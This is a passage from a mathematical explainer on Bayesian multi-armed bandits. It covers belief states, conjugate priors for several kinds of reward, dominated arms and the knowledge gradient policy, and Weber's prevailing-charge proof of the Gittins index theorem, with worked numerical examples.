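F(…, (a_i, b_i), …) = max over i of { a_i/(a_i + b_i) × [1 + β F(…, (a_i + 1, b_i), …)] + b_i/(a_i + b_i) × β F(…, (a_i, b_i + 1), …) }.

The chain has infinitely many states, but discounting allows a cutoff after finitely many pulls. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* reports that a cutoff of 100 pulls or more gives four-figure accuracy for discount factors up to 0.9.

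After n pulls, an arm has n + 1 possible states, since the number of successes can be anything from 0 to n. Over 0 to 100 pulls, that makes 1 + 2 + … + 101 = 5,151 states. With K arms, the joint state consists of 2K counters, a success count and a failure count for each arm. After 100 pulls in total, the counters sum to 100, so the number of possible joint states is the binomial coefficient "100 + 2K − 1 choose 2K − 1".

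| Arms | States of the separate arms, up to 100 pulls each | Joint states after exactly 100 pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,151 | 101 |
| 2 | 10,302 | 176,851 |
| 3 | 15,453 | 97 million |
| 4 | 20,604 | 26 billion |
| 5 | 25,755 | 4.3 trillion |

The joint count covers only the last stage. Including the earlier stages brings the total for five arms to about 47 trillion. The count in the middle column is higher than necessary, because arms with the same prior share the same 5,151 states, rewards and transition probabilities.

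Short problems can still be solved by brute force. Lattimore and Szepesvári estimate that the joint problem with five arms and 50 pulls has about 10^11 states, which would fit on disk, and suggest that the exact answer may be worth computing when the stakes are high. Doubling the pulls to 100 multiplies the number of states by more than 600.

### What is special about this case

Scully and Terenin allow any positive starting values, not just whole numbers, so an arm can start at (0.5, 0.5) and then move through states such as (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). Its state is still the starting point plus the counts of successes and failures.

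The construction also works with priors other than the Beta. With success-or-failure results, the probability of the data is θ^s (1 − θ)^f for any θ, so the counts s and f are a sufficient statistic under every prior. Only the formula for the reward changes. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Its probability of heads is 3/4 on the first toss. This rises to 5/6 after one head, and it is 1/2 forever after a single tail, because a two-headed coin can't land tails. The expected probability after the first toss is 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4, so this arm has no drift either.

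The definition of the state does not involve discounting. Qu and colleagues use belief states to study Thompson sampling, a modern form of Thompson's 1933 idea, with an undiscounted objective. This rule draws one θ for each arm from its current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The beliefs still form a Markov chain, even though the rule never solves the dynamic programming equation.

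The state is small because each pull has only two outcomes, so it leads to one of two new states, and counts of successes and failures are enough to summarize the data. When the reward is a waiting time or a measurement, the belief can still serve as the state, but a short summary of the data exists only for some families of distributions.

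## Which other kinds of unknown reward fit the model?

An arm's outcomes can be counts, waiting times, prices or measurements instead of successes and failures. A decision maker can condense everything learned about an arm into a summary s. The arm is then a bandit process with state s if s meets three requirements.

1. The old summary and the new observation x together determine the new summary.
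2. The summary determines the probability distribution of the next observation.
3. The summary involves that arm only.

The first two requirements supply the transition law, which draws x from the distribution associated with s and then updates s. The third keeps the arms independent and the idle ones frozen, and it fails when several arms share an unknown parameter. As before, r(s) is the expected reward given s. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) defines it the same way for an arm with a continuous range of payoffs. The earlier argument that posterior means and actual cures have equal expected totals doesn't depend on a cure counting as 0 or 1. It holds for any reward whose expected absolute value is finite.

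The second requirement concerns the whole distribution of the next observation, not just its mean. Suppose a slot machine pays 0, 1 or 10, and a gambler's belief gives these payouts weights of 8, 1 and 1. Each payout's probability is its weight divided by the total, and each pull adds 1 to the weight of the payout that came up. The expected reward is (1 + 10)/10 = 1.1. Ten payouts of 1 and a single 10 with nine zeros both total 10 over ten pulls, and both lead to an expected reward of 21/20 = 1.05. But the weights are (8, 11, 1) after the first record and (17, 1, 2) after the second, so the chance of a 10 on the next pull is 5% after the first and 10% after the second. The number of pulls and the total winnings are therefore not enough to serve as this arm's state, but the three weights are.

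### Exponential families

For many common distributions, the number of pulls and the total are enough. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, treats them together. An exponential family, in the form Yu uses, is a set of distributions whose density can be written as

f(x | η) = h(x) exp(ηx − ψ(η)),

where η is the unknown quantity on a suitable scale, h(x) does not involve η, and ψ(η) makes the total probability 1. For a success probability p, η is log(p/(1 − p)). For a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of customers in a day, η is the logarithm of the average count.

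The conjugate prior has a density proportional to exp(γη − τψ(η)), with two numbers γ and τ. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the density of the observation x. The factor h(x) disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

exp(γη − τψ(η)) × exp(ηx − ψ(η)) = exp((γ + x)η − (τ + 1)ψ(η)).

So the state moves from (γ, τ) to (γ + x, τ + 1). Yu interprets γ as a prior sum of observations and τ as a prior sample size, and the expected reward is their ratio γ/τ. For a given η, the mean of x is the derivative ψ′(η). The derivative of exp(γη − τψ(η)) with respect to η is (γ − τψ′(η)) times the same expression. This derivative integrates to zero because the prior density falls to zero at both ends of its range, so the average of ψ′(η) under the prior, which is the expected reward, is γ/τ.

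The expected next mean is (γ + γ/τ)/(τ + 1) = γ/τ, so these arms have no drift. The Beta arm is the case where a = γ and b = τ − γ.

The table gives the state, the update and the predictive law for five kinds of reward. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

| Reward | State | State after observing x | Next observation | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical, with payouts w_1, …, w_m | Weights A_1, …, A_m, with sum A | Add 1 to the weight of the payout that came up | w_j with probability A_j/A | (w_1 A_1 + … + w_m A_m)/A |
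| Poisson (a count) | (γ, τ) | (γ + x, τ + 1) | Negative binomial; equals 0 with probability (τ/(τ + 1))^γ | γ/τ |
| Exponential (a lifetime) | (γ, τ) | (γ + x, τ + 1) | Exceeds y with probability (γ/(γ + y))^(τ+1) | γ/τ |
| Normal, known noise variance σ² | (m, v) | Mean m + (x − m)v/(v + σ²), variance vσ²/(v + σ²) | N(m, v + σ²) | m |
| Normal, unknown noise variance | (m, k, c, d) | m becomes (km + x)/(k + 1), k rises by 1, c by 1/2, d by k(x − m)²/(2(k + 1)) | Student's t with 2c degrees of freedom, center m, squared scale d(k + 1)/(ck) | m |

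In the Poisson row, the belief about the average count is a Gamma distribution with shape γ and rate τ. In the exponential row, the belief about the failure rate is a Gamma distribution with shape τ + 1 and rate γ. The predictive law includes both uncertainty about the parameter and the randomness of the observation. A shopkeeper in state (6, 2) expects 3 customers tomorrow and should put the chance of seeing none at (2/3)^6, or 8.8%. If the shopkeeper knew the average was 3, the chance would be 5%.

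When the noise variance is unknown, the decision maker needs the sum of the squared observations as well as their count and sum. The belief is what Lattimore and Szepesvári call a Gaussian-inverse-gamma distribution. The expected noise variance is d/(c − 1) when c is above 1, and the arm's mean is normal with variance σ²/k given a noise variance of σ². In state (0, 1, 2, 2), where the arm's expected mean is 0, k = 1, c = 2 and d = 2, the expected noise variance is 2. An observation of 4 raises it to 4, and an observation of 0 lowers it to 1.33. A surprising result therefore also makes the decision maker regard single results as less reliable.

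He, Villar and Mavrogonatou (2023) note that earlier experiments used the Gittins index with success-or-failure and normal rewards, and they present the first modification of the rule for exponential rewards.

### A normal arm, pull by pull

Suppose the belief about an arm's mean is N(0, 1) and each reward is the mean plus noise of variance 1. The two variances add, so the first observation X has distribution N(0, 2). The posterior mean is X/2, halfway between the prior mean and the observation. Halving a variable divides its variance by four, so before the pull the posterior mean has distribution N(0, 1/2). The variance of the belief drops from 1 to 1/2 whatever the observation is.

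The first pull resolved 1/2 of the prior variance of 1 and left 1/2. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) uses the general form of this fact, that the variance the belief loses equals the variance of the change in the posterior mean. Most of the learning happens early, because the belief has variance 1/(n + 1) after n pulls. The second pull therefore moves the mean by an amount with variance 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the third by an amount with variance 1/12.

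If we add an arm that always gives 0 and set β = 0.9, no sequence of pulls fixed in advance earns more than 0 on average. A better rule is to pull the normal arm once and then keep whichever arm looks better. The larger of the posterior mean and 0 averages 0.282, which is the posterior mean's standard deviation, 0.707, divided by √(2π). The discount weights of the later steps sum to 9, so this rule earns 2.54 on average. Deciding after two pulls earns 2.64, and deciding after three earns 2.52, because the better information no longer makes up for the delay. Someone who knew the normal arm's mean from the start would earn 3.99.

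The rewards of this arm have no upper or lower limit, so it fails the strict version of the boundedness condition, but it meets the weaker one. The posterior mean is an average of possible values of the true mean, so its expected absolute value never exceeds that of the true mean, which is 0.80 here. At β = 0.9, the expected discounted sum of absolute rewards is therefore at most 8.

Noisier observations make an arm less valuable, even if the belief about its mean is the same. Yao proves this by comparing two people with identical beliefs about the means of their arms, one of whom sees less noisy rewards. That person can add random noise to each reward before looking at it and then follow any stopping rule the other person could use. The added noise averages zero, so the person with the less noisy arm earns at least as much.

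### When no short summary exists

For some arms, no summary of the rewards is shorter than the full record. One example is noise with a double exponential distribution, where the density of x is proportional to exp(−|x − μ|) and μ is the unknown mean. If the initial belief is flat over a very wide range, observations of 0 and 4 make every value of μ between 0 and 4 equally likely and the values outside less likely. Observations of 1 and 3 do the same for the values between 1 and 3, and two observations of 2 give a belief with a sharp peak at 2. All three pairs have the same sum and, by symmetry, the same posterior mean, but they lead to different beliefs and different predictions. Each further observation adds another bend to the density of the belief.

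Such an arm still fits the model, because the whole posterior can be the state. Even a list of the arm's past rewards meets the three requirements. The only drawback is that the state can be large. Edwards likewise describes conjugate priors as a choice statisticians make for mathematical tractability.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman found independently in 1935 and 1936, explains why the convenient cases are so similar. Suppose the observations are independent, with a smooth density that is positive on the same set of values for every value of the parameter. If a continuous sufficient statistic has a fixed number of components however many observations arrive, then the distributions form an exponential family (possibly one with several components, such as the normal with unknown variance). Continuity rules out statistics that, for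 example, store many observations in one number by interleaving their decimal digits.

The theorem does not cover uniform rewards, because their range depends on the parameter. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that the uniform distributions have a conjugate prior, the Pareto distribution, although they are not an exponential family. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. A Pareto belief with state (M, k) gives zero probability to θ below M and a density proportional to θ^(−k−1) above it. An observation x has density 1/θ if θ is at least x, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the belief by this density gives a Pareto belief with state (max(M, x), k + 1). For k above 1, the mean of θ is kM/(k − 1), and the expected reward is half that.

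In state (10, 2) the expected reward is 10. With probability 2/3 the next reward is below 10. The state then becomes (10, 3), and the expected reward falls to 7.5, whether the reward was 0.1 or 9.9. A reward x above 10 leads to state (x, 3) and an expected reward of 3x/4. So a reward of 12 lowers the expected reward from 10 to 9, even though 12 is more than the gambler expected. This can't happen in the exponential families above, where the new mean (γ + x)/(τ + 1) is always between the old mean and x.

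The state is also short for any kind of reward if the prior allows only finitely many candidate distributions. With five candidates, the state is their five probabilities, which Bayes' rule updates.

### Arms with a completely unknown distribution

A decision maker may not want to assume any family of reward distributions. *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits* (Clayton and Berry, 1985) treats the arm's entire reward distribution as unknown and uses a Dirichlet process as the prior. This extends the categorical arm to payouts that can be any number. The decision maker specifies a best guess F for the reward distribution and a weight M for how strongly they hold it. For any division of the possible rewards into finitely many ranges, the belief about the ranges' probabilities is the same as for a categorical arm whose weights are M times those probabilities under F.

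The update also resembles the categorical one. In *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (Yu, 2011), the state starts as the weighted distribution MF, and each observation x adds a weight of 1 at the point x. The next reward follows this distribution, rescaled to a total of 1. After n observations, the next reward is a fresh draw from F with probability M/(M + n). Otherwise it repeats one of the earlier rewards, each equally likely.

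Suppose F is uniform between 0 and 10 and M = 2. The expected reward is 5. After a reward of 8, it becomes (2 × 5 + 8)/3 = 6, and under the updated belief the next reward has probability 1/3 of being exactly 8 again. This suits a machine with fixed prizes but not a continuous measurement, where exact repeats hardly ever occur.

Clayton and Berry compared one such arm with an arm whose distribution is known, using a fixed number of pulls and no discounting. They found that the best strategy stays with the unknown arm after it gives a large enough reward. Chattopadhyay's *Two-Armed Dirichlet Bandits with Discounting* (1994) extended this to two unknown arms and discounted rewards. When the pulls continue forever and the discount factor is a constant β, the arms form a simple family, because each arm's state depends only on its own rewards.

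The index is hard to compute for such arms because the state keeps growing. Scully and Terenin list efficient computation for general chains with infinitely many states among the remaining challenges. Vashishtha and Maillard (2025), in *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits*, use the same priors with a version of Thompson sampling, which needs no index but is not designed to achieve the optimal discounted total.

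### Rewards that differ from observations

So far the decision maker has observed the reward itself, but the model doesn't require this. The observation updates the belief, and the reward can be any quantity whose expected value the belief determines. A doctor may learn from a patient's blood pressure but care about strokes, or a company may subtract the cost of each test from its reward.

In Gittins's target processes, only the first observation to reach a target value T counts. For example, a chemist might test compounds from several chemical families, looking for one whose potency is at least T. Each family is an arm, and each test reveals one compound's potency. The search fits the model if every arm has an extra final state. An arm gives a reward of 0 until an observation reaches T, then moves to the final state and gives a reward of 1 each time it is played. No arm ever gives more than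 1, so after the first hit it is best to stay with the successful arm forever. If the hit occurs on the nth test, the discounted total is β^n/(1 − β), so maximizing its expected value amounts to finding a good compound early.

Suppose the target is 2 and the measurement noise has variance 1. Family A has a known mean potency of 0.5, so a test succeeds with probability 6.7%. The belief about family B's mean is N(0, 1), so the next measurement has distribution N(0, 2) and succeeds with probability 7.9%. Family B has the higher chance despite its lower expected potency, because its measurements are more spread out. The chemist also has to record the potencies themselves, because results of 1.9 and −1 from family B are both failures, but the first raises the family's chance of success on the next test to 19.6% and the second lowers it to 2.1%.

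### Means that change with use

The unknown mean can change, as long as it changes only when someone pulls the arm. For example, a cutting tool wears with use, and a game may become more or less fun as someone plays it. The belief about the mean must then account for this change after each pull.

Suppose the true mean of the earlier normal arm, with belief N(0, 1) and noise of variance 1, shifts after each pull by a random amount with average 0 and variance 1/2. The observation reduces the variance of the belief from 1 to 1/2, and the shift raises it back to 1, so the player never becomes more certain of the true mean. Only the mean of the belief changes, by an amount with distribution N(0, 1/2) on every pull. Without the shifts, these changes became smaller from pull to pull.

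The arm still fits the model because both the belief and the true mean stay the same while it is idle. If the mean also shifted during idle steps, the arm would be restless.

### How beliefs affect an arm's value

Some facts about the best choice hold for whole classes of arms and don't require calculating indices. They concern Bellman's critical number for the choice between an unknown arm and a sure arm, which is the Gittins index when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon.

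For exponential families with conjugate priors, Yu proved that the index rises with the expected reward γ/τ if τ is fixed, and never rises as τ grows if the expected reward is fixed. So if two arms have the same expected reward, the one the decision maker knows less about is at least as attractive. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, had already shown this for success-or-failure and normal arms. They split the index into the expected immediate reward and a learning component, which is larger for the more uncertain arm.

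Yu's proof of the second result uses two facts. The value of the problem is a convex function of an arm's mean, because the player can always switch, and a smaller τ makes the next posterior mean more spread out. A convex function bends upward, as the larger of m and 0 does, so its average is higher when its argument is more spread out. For the normal arm with belief N(0, 1), which has τ = 1, the larger of the next mean and 0 averaged 0.282. With τ = 4, the next mean has a variance of only 1/20, and the average is 0.089.

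These results don't settle the choice between the two drugs introduced at the start, since drug 2 has the higher estimated cure rate but the doctor knows less about drug 1. They do rule out choosing an arm that has a lower expected reward and a larger τ than another. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) call such an arm dominated in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, and they found that the knowledge gradient policy, a popular shortcut, can choose one. This policy assumes that the player will learn only from the next pull and then stay with the arm that has the highest expected reward.

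Suppose the rewards are exponential lifetimes, with one arm in state (12, 3) and another in state (12, 4). Their expected rewards are 4 and 3, so the second arm is dominated. Even a lifetime of 0 from the first arm would only lower its expected reward to 12/4 = 3, the same as the second arm's. No single pull of the first arm can make the second look better, so the policy assigns no value to learning about the first. It does assign value to learning about the second, because a lifetime above 8 would put that arm ahead. At β = 0.95 the policy estimates a total reward of 80 for starting with the first arm and 80.5 for starting with the second, so it picks the dominated arm. This choice is wrong because the estimates leave out what later pulls of the first arm could reveal.

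Yu's comparison also holds for some priors that are not conjugate. For success-or-failure arms with equal means, it is enough that the ratio of the more concentrated prior density to the other is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upward. Whether a weaker condition suffices was open when Yu wrote. Berry conjectured in 1972 that, with a fixed number of equally weighted pulls and two success-or-failure arms with the same expected reward, one should start with the less familiar arm. That was also open when Yu wrote. The same claim is true for infinitely many discounted pulls, because the less familiar arm has the higher index.

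Suppose an unknown arm and a sure arm are equally good, and the player pulls the unknown one once. For exponential families, Yu showed that if the result is below the unknown arm's expected reward, the sure arm is the best choice from then on. For Dirichlet-process arms, any result below the sure payment is enough to make the player switch. If the expected reward is 5 and the sure payment is 6, the player should switch even after a reward of 5.9. Clayton and Berry had conjectured the Dirichlet result from numerical evidence. Yu suspected that it also holds for exponential families but could not prove it.

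The greedy policy is optimal when each arm follows one of the same two reward distributions and the player doesn't know which. An arm's state is then the probability p that it has the better distribution. In *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) proved that the index strictly increases with p. The expected reward does too, so both rank the arms in the same order, and the greedy policy is the only optimal one for every discount factor and every pair of distributions.

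Suppose every drug cures either 60% or 40% of patients, with equal probability at the start. A cure multiplies the odds that a drug is a good one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between cures and failures matters. A drug with 51 cures in 101 patients therefore has the same probability of being good, p = 0.6, as a drug with one cure in one patient. Its expected cure rate is 0.52, against 0.5 for an untried drug, so the doctor should use it. Under a uniform belief about the cure rate, a doctor with a long line of patients and β = 0.9 should instead try the untried drug, because the 101 results would show that the first drug's rate is close to one half, while the untried drug might cure nearly everyone.

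The result requires all the arms to share the same two distributions. Suppose one untried arm has a success probability of 0.9 with probability p = 0.4 and 0.1 otherwise, and the only other arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried arm's expected reward is 0.42, so the greedy policy takes the sure arm forever, for a total discounted reward of 5 at β = 0.9. Pulling the untried arm once, then staying with it after a success and switching to the sure arm after a failure, has an expected total of 0.42 + 9 × (0.42 × 0.786 + 0.58 × 0.5) = 6.0.

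## What is the Gittins index, and why does it solve the problem one arm at a time?

The Gittins index of an arm is the highest average reward per step that a player can get from it by choosing well when to stop, with both the rewards and the steps discounted. Let x be the arm's present state and x(t) its state after t plays, so x(0) = x. The index is

G(x) = max over stopping times τ ≥ 1 of E[r(x(0)) + β r(x(1)) + … + β^(τ−1) r(x(τ−1))] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

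Here τ is the number of plays before the player stops, and it can be infinite. The numerator is the expected discounted reward and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The player has to play at least once, because stopping immediately would give 0/0.

Stopping after one play gives a ratio equal to the immediate reward r(x), so an arm's index is never below r(x). If an arm's reward is constant, every stopping time gives that reward as the ratio, so the index is that reward. If an arm's rewards can only fall, its index is also r(x), since every further play would lower the average.

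The two rows of known rewards (3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1 and 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7) show how the maximum works. Because the rewards are not random, a stopping time is just a number of plays. At β = 0.9 the ratios are as follows.

| Plays before stopping | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row A | 3.00 | 6.32 | 5.62 | 6.34 | 7.25 | 6.46 |
| Row B | 5.00 | 5.47 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 5.93 | 6.06 |

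For example, the first five rewards of row A have a discounted total of 29.674, and five steps have a discounted length of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.095, so the ratio is 7.25. Only zeros follow the sixth reward, so longer stretches have lower ratios. The index is 7.25 for row A and 6.67 for row B, so the player should start with row A.

After five plays, row A has only a reward of 1 left, so its index drops to 1. The player moves to row B and plays it four times. Row B then has rewards of 2 and 7 left, and its index is (2 + 0.9 × 7)/1.9 = 4.37. This is still above 1, so the player finishes row B before taking the last reward of row A. This order turned out to be the best of all 924.

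### The index of an untried drug

With an uncertain arm, the stopping time can depend on the results. Suppose our belief about a drug's cure rate is uniform, Beta(1, 1), and β = 0.9. Stopping after any fixed number of patients gives a ratio of 0.5, because before we see any results, the expected cure rate for every patient is 0.5.

A better rule is to use the drug until its first failure. The patient at time t gets the drug only if the first t patients all recovered, which has probability 1/(t + 1). The expected discounted time is therefore

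1 + β/2 + β²/3 + … = L/β, where L = −ln(1 − β) = 2.303.

The patient at time t also recovers with probability 1/(t + 2), so the expected discounted number of cures is

1/2 + β/3 + β²/4 + … = (L − β)/β².

The totals are 1.732 cures and 2.558 steps, and their ratio is 0.677. In general it simplifies to 1/β − 1/L.

The index divides one expectation by another, rather than averaging the ratios from individual runs. For this rule, that average is only about 0.37. It gives an unlucky run that ends after one patient as much weight as a lucky run that lasts for thirty.

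The true index is 0.703, so some other stopping rule must do better. Stopping at the first failure is too early when the drug has already cured several patients. If we allow one failure once the drug has cured two patients, and otherwise keep the same rule, the ratio rises to 0.693.

According to Weber, the best rule is to stop as soon as the index falls below its starting value. A drug with one cure and one failure is in state (2, 2) and has an index of 0.635, so the doctor should stop. With two cures and one failure, the state is (3, 2) and the index is 0.707, so the doctor should continue. By Weber's table, the doctor should continue after a second failure if the drug has had at least five cures by then, and after a third if it has had at least seven.

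### The sure arm and the fair charge

There are two other ways to define the index. One extends Bellman's critical number to any kind of arm. It is the payment λ from a sure arm at which the player is indifferent between playing the sure arm first and playing the uncertain one first.

In this comparison the player only has to decide when to leave the uncertain arm. Playing the sure arm changes nothing, so once it is the right choice, it remains the right choice at every later step.

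The other definition uses a charge instead of a sure arm. Suppose the player must pay λ for each play of the uncertain arm and may stop at any time. The index, which we can call the fair charge, is the highest λ at which the player can play at least once without losing money on average.

To see that all three definitions agree, fix a stopping time τ. Let R be its expected discounted reward and D its expected discounted time, so that D lies between 1 and 1/(1 − β). A sure arm that the player uses forever is worth λ/(1 − β), and one that the player uses only after τ is worth λ × (1/(1 − β) − D). Consider three statements:

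- The ratio is at least λ: R/D ≥ λ.
- Playing until τ at a charge of λ does not lose money: R − λD ≥ 0.
- Playing until τ and then taking the sure arm is at least as good as taking the sure arm at once: R + λ(1/(1 − β) − D) ≥ λ/(1 − β).

Multiplying the ratio inequality by D gives the charge inequality, and adding λ/(1 − β) to both sides of the charge inequality gives the sure-arm inequality. So for each stopping time τ, all three hold for the same values of λ. Under each definition, the index is the highest λ for which some stopping time satisfies the inequality.

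The two comparisons agree for row A. At λ = 7, five plays bring in 29.67 and incur 4.095 × 7 = 28.67 in charges, for a profit of 1.01. Playing row A five times and then moving to a sure arm that yields 7 is worth 71.01, against 70 for the sure arm alone, again a gain of 1.01. At λ = 7.5, both comparisons give a loss of 1.04.

Definitions of the index differ in small details. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* lets the player refuse to play, so the best profit is never below 0, and the index is the lowest charge at which that profit equals 0. Scully and Terenin replace the sure arm with a single payment for stopping. A sure arm that pays λ forever is worth as much as one payment of λ/(1 − β), so their index is 1/(1 − β) times the sure-arm index and ranks the arms in the same order.

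Russo (2023), in *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem*, uses the sure arm to show that the index must have essentially this formula. Suppose some index policy is always optimal, and each sure arm's index is its own payment. When a family consists of one uncertain arm and one sure arm, the policy makes the right choice for every possible payment only if the uncertain arm's index equals the payment at which the player is indifferent between the two arms.

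### The theorem

According to the Gittins index theorem, a policy that always advances an arm with the highest index G_i(x_i) maximizes expected discounted reward in any simple family of alternative bandit processes, meaning any family that satisfies the eight conditions listed earlier. If several arms tie for the highest index, the policy can advance any of them. Scully and Terenin also prove the converse, that a policy that sometimes advances an arm with a lower index is not optimal.

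By the theorem, drug 1 is the better choice in the opening example because its index is 0.518, compared with 0.514 for drug 2.

Kleinberg points out that the theorem is equivalent to a property that sounds much more natural, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an arm is the best choice from a family, removing a different arm should leave it the best choice.

Suppose this property holds, and two arms have indices of 0.70 and 0.63. If we add a sure arm that pays 0.67, the arm with index 0.63 can't be the best of the three, because the sure arm would be better if those two were alone. The sure arm can't be the best either, because the arm with index 0.70 would be better in the same comparison. So the arm with index 0.70 is the best of the three, and by the property it stays the best when we remove the sure arm. Conversely, the theorem implies the property, since the arm with the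 highest index still has it after other arms are removed. Kleinberg notes that nobody has found a direct proof of the property, so the known proofs all use the index or something like it.

### Prevailing charges

The proof in Weber (1992), *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, uses a fair charge. Suppose a gambler pays the owner of an arm for every play. The owner first sets the charge at the arm's index, which is fair because the gambler's best possible expected profit is then 0. The gambler achieves this profit by playing until the index falls below the charge.

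At that point a further play would lose money on average, so the owner lowers the charge to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue. The owner does this every time the index reaches a new low and never raises the charge, even if the index recovers. The current charge, called the prevailing charge, therefore equals the lowest index the arm has had so far.

Suppose an untried drug gives two cures and then two failures. Its index starts at 0.703, rises to 0.800 and 0.845 after the cures, and falls to 0.707 and 0.601 after the failures. The prevailing charge is 0.703 for each of the first four patients and 0.601 for the fifth. For the two rows, the charges are:

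- Row A: 7.25 for each of the first five plays, then 1.
- Row B: 6.67 for each of the first four plays, then 4.37 for each of the last two.

A round is a stretch of plays at the same charge. Each round starts when the index reaches a new low, and at that moment the charge equals the index. During the round the index may be higher than the charge but never lower.

Now the gambler faces all K arms, each with its own prevailing charge. At each step the gambler picks one arm, collects its reward and pays its charge. The real decision maker pays no charges, and we use them only to bound how much any policy can earn.

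### No policy makes a profit

Whatever the gambler does, the expected discounted rewards do not exceed the expected discounted charges. For a single arm, this follows from the definition of the fair charge. At the start of each round, the charge is the fair charge for the arm's current state. At that charge, no stopping time gives a positive expected profit, even one that quits partway through the round. So no round has a positive expected profit, and neither does the total over all rounds.

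With several arms, the gambler can also interrupt a round, play another arm and return later. *Gittins Index Theorem* (Kesselheim, 2020) handles this by adding up the stretches between interruptions and assuming that none of them can be profitable. But a stretch that begins in the middle of a round can be very profitable, because the index may by then be well above the charge. The conclusion is correct, but it needs a different argument.

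A gambler who always takes the larger next reward plays row B twice, switches to row A for five plays, and then returns to row B. The first two plays of row B bring in 5 and 6 at a charge of 6.67 each, for a discounted loss of 2.28. The next two plays of row B bring in 2 and 15 at the same charge. If they followed immediately, they would gain 2.28 and the round would break even. Coming five steps later, they gain only 0.59 × 2.28 = 1.35, so the gambler loses 0.93 on the round.

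The same holds in general. If the gambler has spent d steps on other arms before a certain play of this arm, the discount factor for that play is β^d times what it would have been without interruptions. Since d never decreases from one play to the next, β^d starts at 1 or less and never rises.

Because the factor β^d never rises, it has the same effect on the expected profit as a chance of quitting. Suppose a second gambler plays this arm without interruption but sometimes quits at random, so that the chance of still being there for a given play is β^d. This gambler has the same expected profit from the arm as the first one. Quitting at random is one way of deciding when to stop, and no way of doing so gives a positive expected profit, so interruptions can't make the expected profit positive either.

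This step uses several of the model's conditions:

- Idle arms stay frozen (condition 3), so an interruption changes neither the arm's next reward nor its charge.
- The arms are independent (condition 1). The interruptions may depend on what happens on other arms, but those results tell the gambler nothing about this one.
- The reward depends only on the arm's own state (condition 4), so we can treat each arm's profit separately and add them up.
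- The discount factor is constant (condition 7), so a delay of d steps multiplies everything that follows by β^d.
- The expected totals are finite (condition 8), so adding over infinitely many plays causes no trouble.

### Playing the highest charge first collects the most

The gambler pays the most by always playing the arm with the highest prevailing charge. To see this, suppose the results of every future play are already determined, as with the stacks of sealed envelopes. Each arm then has a fixed sequence of charges that never rises, and the gambler only decides how to interleave the sequences.

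Weber gives an example with charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 on one arm and 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2 on the other. Always playing the arm with the higher charge produces the single falling sequence 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Later payments are discounted more, so putting the largest ones first gives the highest total.

More precisely, let S_N be the sum of the first N charges that the gambler pays. The discounted total of all charges is

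(1 − β) × (S_1 + β S_2 + β² S_3 + …).

If the gambler always plays the highest charge, the first N payments are the N largest across all the sequences. No other order gives a larger S_N for any N, so none gives a larger discounted total. This argument also covers policies that abandon some arms forever, which Kesselheim leaves out to keep the proof short.

The gambler doesn't need to know the future to do this. The highest charge available now is always at least as high as any that could come later, so a gambler who could look into every envelope would choose the same order. A later reward, however, can be higher than any available now, as the 3 at the front of row A showed.

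The argument requires each arm's sequence of charges to be the same under every policy. Idle arms must therefore stay frozen and independent, and there can be no choice within an arm (condition 5). If the doctor could also choose the dose of a drug, the sequence of charges would depend on the doses. The argument also requires that the gambler plays exactly one arm at each step (condition 2), that every arm is always available (condition 6), and that all arms have the same discount factor (condition 7). If an arm with a high charge could be temporarily unavailable, the gambler might have to pay a lower charge first.

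### The index policy breaks even

We still need to show that a gambler who follows the index policy loses nothing. We start at a moment when every arm is at the beginning of a round, as is true at the outset, so each arm's charge equals its index. The policy picks the arm with the highest index. During the round, that arm's index stays at or above its charge, while the other arms are frozen, so their indices don't change. The arm therefore still has the highest index, and the policy keeps playing it until the round ends. Every arm is then at the beginning of a round again.

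The index policy thus completes every round without interruption, and each completed round breaks even on average. The policy also always plays the arm with the highest prevailing charge. (If two arms tie, the policy may leave an arm whose index equals its charge. Stopping there breaks even too, so ties do no harm.)

For any policy, we can now combine the three results:

expected rewards of the policy ≤ expected charges under the policy ≤ expected charges under the index policy = expected rewards of the index policy.

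No policy can therefore earn more than the index policy, which proves the theorem.

The two rows show two ways an order of play can fall short. Always taking the larger next reward interrupts a round, so the rewards come to 45.38 and the charges to 46.31. Taking four rewards from row B, then five from row A, then the rest of row B never interrupts a round, and the rewards and charges both come to 45.95. This order falls short only because the charges of 6.67 come before those of 7.25. The index order avoids both mistakes, and its rewards and charges both come to 46.76.

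Russo calls Weber's argument beautiful but thinks it takes a lot of sophistication to be sure that it is rigorous. The treatment of interruptions is probably the main reason. Weber also used the argument to prove a new result, that the value of adding an arm never increases as the family grows. For example, row B is worth 28.40 on its own but adds only 16.49 to row A, raising the total from 30.26 to 46.76.

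### What other proofs add

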